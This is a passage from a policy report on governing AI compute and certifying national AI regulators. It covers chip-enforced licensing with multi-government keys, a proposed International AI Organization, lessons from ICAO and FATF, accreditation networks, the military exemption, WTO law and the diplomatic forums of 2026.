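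A stable agreement isn't necessarily the safer one. Under verification alone, both sides keep many unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapses, the race that follows could be sudden and dangerous. But the model provides a good reason not to begin with enforced rules, because states would be relying on new, untested devices to have no serious flaws.

Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise called a binding commitment. A state sets its own chips to follow a rule for a fixed period and can't undo the setting before the period ends. Rivals could make matching commitments and renew them well before they expire. Neither side would have to accept rules written by someone else, and if one failed to renew, the other would have some warning.

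### Capture and pressure on smaller states

A group with enough votes could use the system for its own purposes. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, warns that governments could use chip controls to monitor legitimate research, hold back commercial competitors or deny computing power to political opponents. He proposes that any restriction require authorisation from several governments, just as arming some nuclear weapons requires more than one authorised person. He also proposes a public log of every licence and refusal, rules that lapse unless governments renew them, and seats for civil society organisations on the oversight body.

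The requirement for several signatures is the strongest of these protections because the chip itself can enforce it, whereas a log can only expose abuse, not restart disabled chips. Aarne and Petrie also consider rules that limit future rules, such as a ban on discriminating against a particular country, but nobody knows how to write such a ban precisely enough for a chip to check. A simpler version would allow updates only to loosen restrictions. This would prevent governments from adding restrictions abusively, but also from adding them after discovering a new danger.

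Smaller states have less to gain from a veto system, because they are unlikely to have one. Gomes cites a count of only 30 countries that host public cloud regions with GPUs, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. He fears that poorer countries would get a system they "can use but cannot govern". He also cites a warning that putting a remote off-switch in chips could deter even America's allies from buying them.

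Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states act together as one approver. The group would need its own voting rule. If 11 of 20 members had to sign, a large power could block a decision only by winning over or intimidating ten of them. This is harder than pressuring one government, but a power that supplies many of the members with chips or loans might still manage it. Gomes also proposes regional offices, under bodies such as the African Union, to check compliance. These offices would give smaller states their own evidence when they disagree with a large power, but would not give them a vote.

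### Stolen keys, lost keys and dishonest chips

With three-of-five approval, a thief needs three countries' keys to issue a false licence. Under the any-one rule, a thief with a single key could license as many chips as they liked. Petrie recommends storing keys in specialised secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a theft affects only some chips.

A country could also lose its key, or an attacker could destroy it. Three-of-five approval still works after two countries have lost their keys, but if all five must sign, one missing key could eventually stop every chip. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each copy could also be stolen. Licences that last for days would give operators time to restore a broken connection, or to deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device.

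Replacing a compromised key could be difficult. Petrie would build the public keys into the chip's circuits to prevent tampering, so governments couldn't replace them later. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor can accept a new list of signers through an update, which makes recovery easier but gives attackers another target.

Even secure keys are useless if the chip doesn't check the signatures. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of the main blocs watch the factories and that perhaps one device in 1,000 be tested extensively. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. If it slipped in 10,000, enough for a substantial secret training run, inspectors would almost certainly test at least one.

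## An international body that certifies countries

A government could rely on another country's regulators instead of checking that country's chips or compute records one by one, provided it knew that the regulators did their work properly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to check this. The IAIO would set minimum standards for AI regulation and certify the countries that met them. Participating countries would refuse products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips. The IAIO has not been created, but aviation and finance have had similar bodies for decades.

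### What the certificate covers

The IAIO would issue certificates, national governments would hold them, and customs or export-licensing offices in other countries would verify them. Each certificate would cover a government's laws and its ability to enforce them, so it wouldn't name a developer or model, or give an amount of compute.

Trager and colleagues suggest that certified countries should have to license:

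- models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, with the developer describing its methods, data and hardware in advance;
- companies that train models above a certain amount of compute, which would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules so far;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed customers and report those training leading models.

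The split run passes 10^24 FLOP after 14 hours. Even if A and B each counted only the work on their own territory, the developer would need a licence in both, and it would have to spread the run over about 150 countries to avoid needing one anywhere. The data-centre limit is easier to get around. At the split run's speed, 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so an operator just below the limit could host the training of a model that needs a licence without needing one itself.

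National regulators would continue to supervise companies in their own countries, partly because international inspectors at a leading laboratory might learn training methods that rival states want. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but its own courts and officials would impose any penalties. This would help poorer countries take part, but the IAIO would then base its certification of those countries partly on its own monitoring.

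### Gaining and losing certification

To be certified, a government would have to pass the required laws, set up a regulator or arrange for monitoring by the IAIO, and let assessors examine the laws and the means of enforcing them. In a stronger version, it would also have to write the trade restrictions into its own law.

Trager and colleagues favour this condition because punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually hurts the governments that do it, so each would rather leave it to the others. Here, a government that didn't enforce the restrictions would lose its own certificate. They concede that the arrangement could collapse if a large market left. Suppose a country sells 70% of its AI exports to members, including 40% to a single member. If that member leaves, only 30% of the country's AI exports still depend on certification, and it may decide to leave as well.

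The proposal has less detail on how a country would lose its certificate. Aviation and financial regulators normally begin with a list of faults and a plan to correct them, then warn other countries if the government doesn't follow the plan. An AI scheme would also need a rule for models already in training. If A lost its certificate on day 60 of the split run, C would have to decide whether the finished model came from a certified country. A cut-off date would work if A's regulator had been careless but not if it had been dishonest, as with website authorities.

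### What a customs office would have to check

A customs officer can't tell from looking at a car where somebody trained its driving software. To apply the import rule, the officer would need to know:

1. which models the car contains and, in the broadest version of the rule, which ones its engineers used to design it;
2. where developers trained each model, including any later training by another company;
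3. whether those countries held certificates at the time;
4. whether the models in the car are the ones in the documents.

The officer could answer only the third question independently, from the IAIO's records, and would have to rely on the importer's declaration for the rest. If A had a certificate and B didn't, the developer of the split run would have a reason to mention only A. C would need signed records covering the whole run, so individual models would still need credentials even if countries were certified.

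The broadest version looks unworkable because engineers in most industries now use AI, so almost every manufactured product would need paperwork. A rule limited to AI models and products that contain or connect to them would be easier to apply. But a chatbot sold over the internet doesn't pass through customs, so C would have to act against app stores, cloud providers or business customers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than goods. Restrictions on exporting chips would be more practical.

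### Aviation audits

ICAO, the UN aviation agency that runs the directory of passport keys, also audits how well governments supervise their airlines and airports. Each government's score is the share of audit questions it answers satisfactorily. The average was 68.67% in the audits of 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024*, and only 56.05% for accident investigation. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives a worldwide average of 69% for 2025, while the trade publication Aviación al Día reports 69.8%. The main weaknesses were in correcting known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections.

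The IAIO would certify only countries in full compliance, and these scores suggest that few would qualify. If its standard had ten requirements and each country had an independent 69% chance of meeting each one, only about 2.4% of countries (0.69^10) would meet all ten. The real share would be higher because well-run regulators tend to do well on all requirements, but the IAIO would probably still need a lower pass mark, with a few mandatory requirements.

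In serious cases ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results USOAP Interactive Viewer* explains that this means a state's oversight is inadequate, not necessarily that a particular airline is unsafe. ICAO gives its findings to all member states, which each decide what to do.

Thailand shows how much those decisions can differ. ICAO announced a concern about Thailand's oversight in June 2015, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded the country's rating that December, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until April 2025. A country certified by the IAIO could likewise face a stricter test from its largest customer.

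Trager and colleagues point out that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The drop is weak evidence that certifying countries makes flying safer, because aircraft and navigation also improved greatly and ICAO's universal audits began only in 1999.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

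The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors check a country's laws against 40 recommendations and separately judge whether the country achieves 11 practical outcomes. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and those with the most serious weaknesses on a "black list". A country normally leaves the grey list after assessors visit and confirm the changes.

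In 2022, 76% of countries complied with the recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, according to the FATF figures that Trager and colleagues cite. But countries have improved their laws much more than their enforcement. In the same 2022 review, the FATF found that about half of countries had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, and only 9% were applying them effectively.

In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP, or about $23 billion for an economy of $300 billion. An earlier study of payment records by Matthew Collin and colleagues found a smaller effect, a fall of up to 10% in the number of payments listed countries receive from abroad. Both estimates are uncertain because countries often get listed when investors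 have other reasons to leave.

Much of this pressure comes from banks, which charge customers in listed countries more or refuse their business. A public list of countries with weak AI oversight might have a similar effect even without import bans, if large companies stopped buying models from those countries for fear of liability. Few companies would do this unless insurers or courts gave them a reason.

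The FATF has published criteria for listing, but politics also influences the outcome. According to press reports from February 2018, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey at first opposed listing Pakistan, and the United States and its allies succeeded once China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections. Pakistan remained on the grey list from that June until October 2022. In 2021 India's foreign minister credited his government with keeping it there. Pakistan's controls did have serious gaps, but a country with the same gaps and more diplomatic support might have avoided being listed.

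Large economies also get gentler treatment. In 2016 FATF assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on disclosing who owns companies, but FATF never put the country on its grey list. In 2019 European Union member states unanimously rejected a draft of the EU's own list that included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. An IAIO would face even stronger pressure, because its most important decisions would concern the countries that sell the world its chips and models.

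### Accreditation bodies that assess one another

Governments could get some of the same assurance without a central certifier. In many industries, a company hires a private certification body to check that it follows a standard. A national accreditation body examines the certifier, and accreditation bodies from other countries examine that accreditation body. Accreditation bodies that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, so a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate from another.

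Two organisations ran these agreements until the end of 2025. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) mainly covered certifiers of management systems and products, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspection bodies. They merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which began work on 1 January 2026.

The most relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and arranged regular reviews. A companion standard from July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, specifies what certifiers need to know and how they should audit companies. Accreditation bodies join the international arrangement one field at a time, so C would have to check that A's body had passed an assessment for this particular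 standard.

The certificate covers a company's procedures, so the developer of the split run could hold a valid one without telling the certifier how much compute it used. Foreign regulators also have no general duty to accept the certificate. The company chooses and pays its certifier, as in the EU's system of notified bodies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) reports that companies are unsure which of the many AI standards to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

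| | Aviation (ICAO) | Finance (FATF) | AI (proposed IAIO) | Accreditation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | Governments' oversight | Laws and their results | Laws and enforcement | National accreditation bodies |
| Result | Scores and warnings | Ratings and public lists | Certificate for a country | Equivalent accreditations |
| Who acts on it | Other aviation authorities | Governments and banks | Customs and export offices | Buyers and some regulators |

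The network's advantage is that it already operates in many countries and needs no treaty. It could eventually accredit laboratories to check compute records, if somebody first wrote a standard for counting FLOP. But it can't make a government pass a law or regulate a developer that doesn't want a certificate.

### How ready countries are

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) scores 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, one of the study's two leaders, also co-authored the 2023 proposal. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing decisions across borders.

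| Capacity | Countries with fairly stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation methods | 14 |
| Recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing across borders | 7 at most |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Registering AI assets, auditing activity and detecting anomalies | 6 |
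| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |

An IAIO would therefore find far more countries that can write standards than can exchange and act on evidence. The study is only a rough guide to mutual recognition, because it combines certificates, disputes and enforcement in a single indicator. A country with good courts could score well without any agreement to recognise anyone else's certificates. The study also cautions against reading its results as a ranking.

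### Would large states accept review?

The United States and China could probably manage without the IAIO's approval. Both have large home markets, and export restrictions would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Both governments may also suspect assessors of spying on their laboratories.

Trager and colleagues reply that domestic regulators would keep company secrets away from the international body. The researchers would also consider reserving seats on the body's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Both countries already undergo ICAO audits and FATF evaluations, so they don't reject outside review in principle. Trager and colleagues recognise that the comparison has limits, because powerful states share an interest in safe flights but compete directly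 over AI.

They suggest that a smaller group of countries could go first. Its members would trust one another more and agree faster, though outsiders might regard the standards as illegitimate. If the group included the largest buyers of AI services, it would still have some influence over the United States and China, because companies there want to sell abroad.

### Laws that exist only on paper

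A government could pass model legislation, receive its certificate and then leave its regulator without staff. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes this as one of two common failures of certification, in which an organisation displays the symbol without doing what it stands for. In the other, organisations follow the programme faithfully but it doesn't achieve its goal.

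The proposed remedy is to assess results as well as laws, as the FATF does. The FATF's figures show that this is more reliable at exposing the gap than at closing it. Results are also harder to judge in AI. Assessors could count inspections and penalties, but a country without penalties may have either honest developers or a regulator that never looks for violations. They would learn more by choosing a known training run and asking officials to produce its licence, chip-hours and compute total from their own files. In the split run, they could also ask A's regulator whether it knew about the site in B.

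### The military exemption

The proposal covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for the armed forces or intelligence services. A government could therefore keep a large training run outside the civilian regulator's oversight by calling it military. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that similar exemptions recur across the countries it covers, and that military AI often falls under unpublished rules. Outsiders who find no rule therefore can't tell whether one exists.

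Trager and colleagues answer that arms control is slow and that waiting for it would leave most advanced AI unregulated. American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the federal government. Trager and colleagues also expect civilian rules to influence military systems, which rely on many of the same suppliers.

That is a good reason to begin with civilian AI, but it doesn't deal with relabelling. C could refuse the exemption to any model sold commercially, whatever its developer called the training run. A model kept inside a defence ministry would still be exempt, as would the chips used to train it. This is a serious problem for any agreement that depends on accounting for a country's total compute.

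### Trade restrictions and trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning one another's goods or treating one member worse than another. They allow exceptions for measures needed to protect life or health, and for essential security interests. Trager and colleagues expect the import and export rules to qualify. A WTO panel would weigh how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much it restricts trade, then ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Following an agreed international standard would help the rules qualify.

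A WTO dispute over shrimp gives some legal support for restricting trade with uncertified countries. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but ruled against the way the United States applied it, partly because officials had insisted that other countries use essentially the American method and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. The United States then made the rules more flexible, and the Appellate Body upheld them in 2001. An AI scheme would therefore be easier to defend if it accepted different laws with comparable results and let every country apply on the same terms.

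The less restrictive alternative could still weaken C's legal case. A careful developer in an uncertified country might offer C an independent audit of its model, and C would have to explain why that wasn't enough. Making exceptions for audited developers would strengthen C's case but reduce the pressure on their governments to join.

The security exception is an uncertain defence. Its text covers action that a government "considers necessary", but WTO panels have ruled since 2019 that they may review such claims, and the United States has rejected rulings against it. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because it lacks judges, so a government that loses a case can block a final ruling by appealing. Retaliation by an important trading partner would probably endanger the scheme more than a legal defeat.

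### The diplomatic steps of 2026

Several countries' AI safety institutes already work together through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes have tested models jointly, and in February 2026 the network published points of agreement on automated evaluations, as World Internet Conference notes. The network could supply some of the IAIO's technical standards and experts, but it doesn't assess governments or issue certificates, and China isn't a member.

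Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, want a treaty to give such a network the power to pause dangerous development. They also quote the British institute's warning that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Certifying countries avoids part of that difficulty, because assessors would check whether a regulator makes developers run the agreed tests. A certificate would still be worth little if the tests missed the main dangers.

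The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks, Axios and Reuters reported. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, and officials can use the talks to discuss common standards. Neither involves one government reviewing the other's regulators or recognising its certificates.

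Two other new forums have broader membership. The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The same month in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe and fair AI development. Of these bodies, this organisation is closest in form to an IAIO because it is a permanent intergovernmental institution. To do the IAIO's job, it would need inspectors, a common standard and members willing to restrict trade. The United States would be unlikely to accept its certificates without a say in awarding them.
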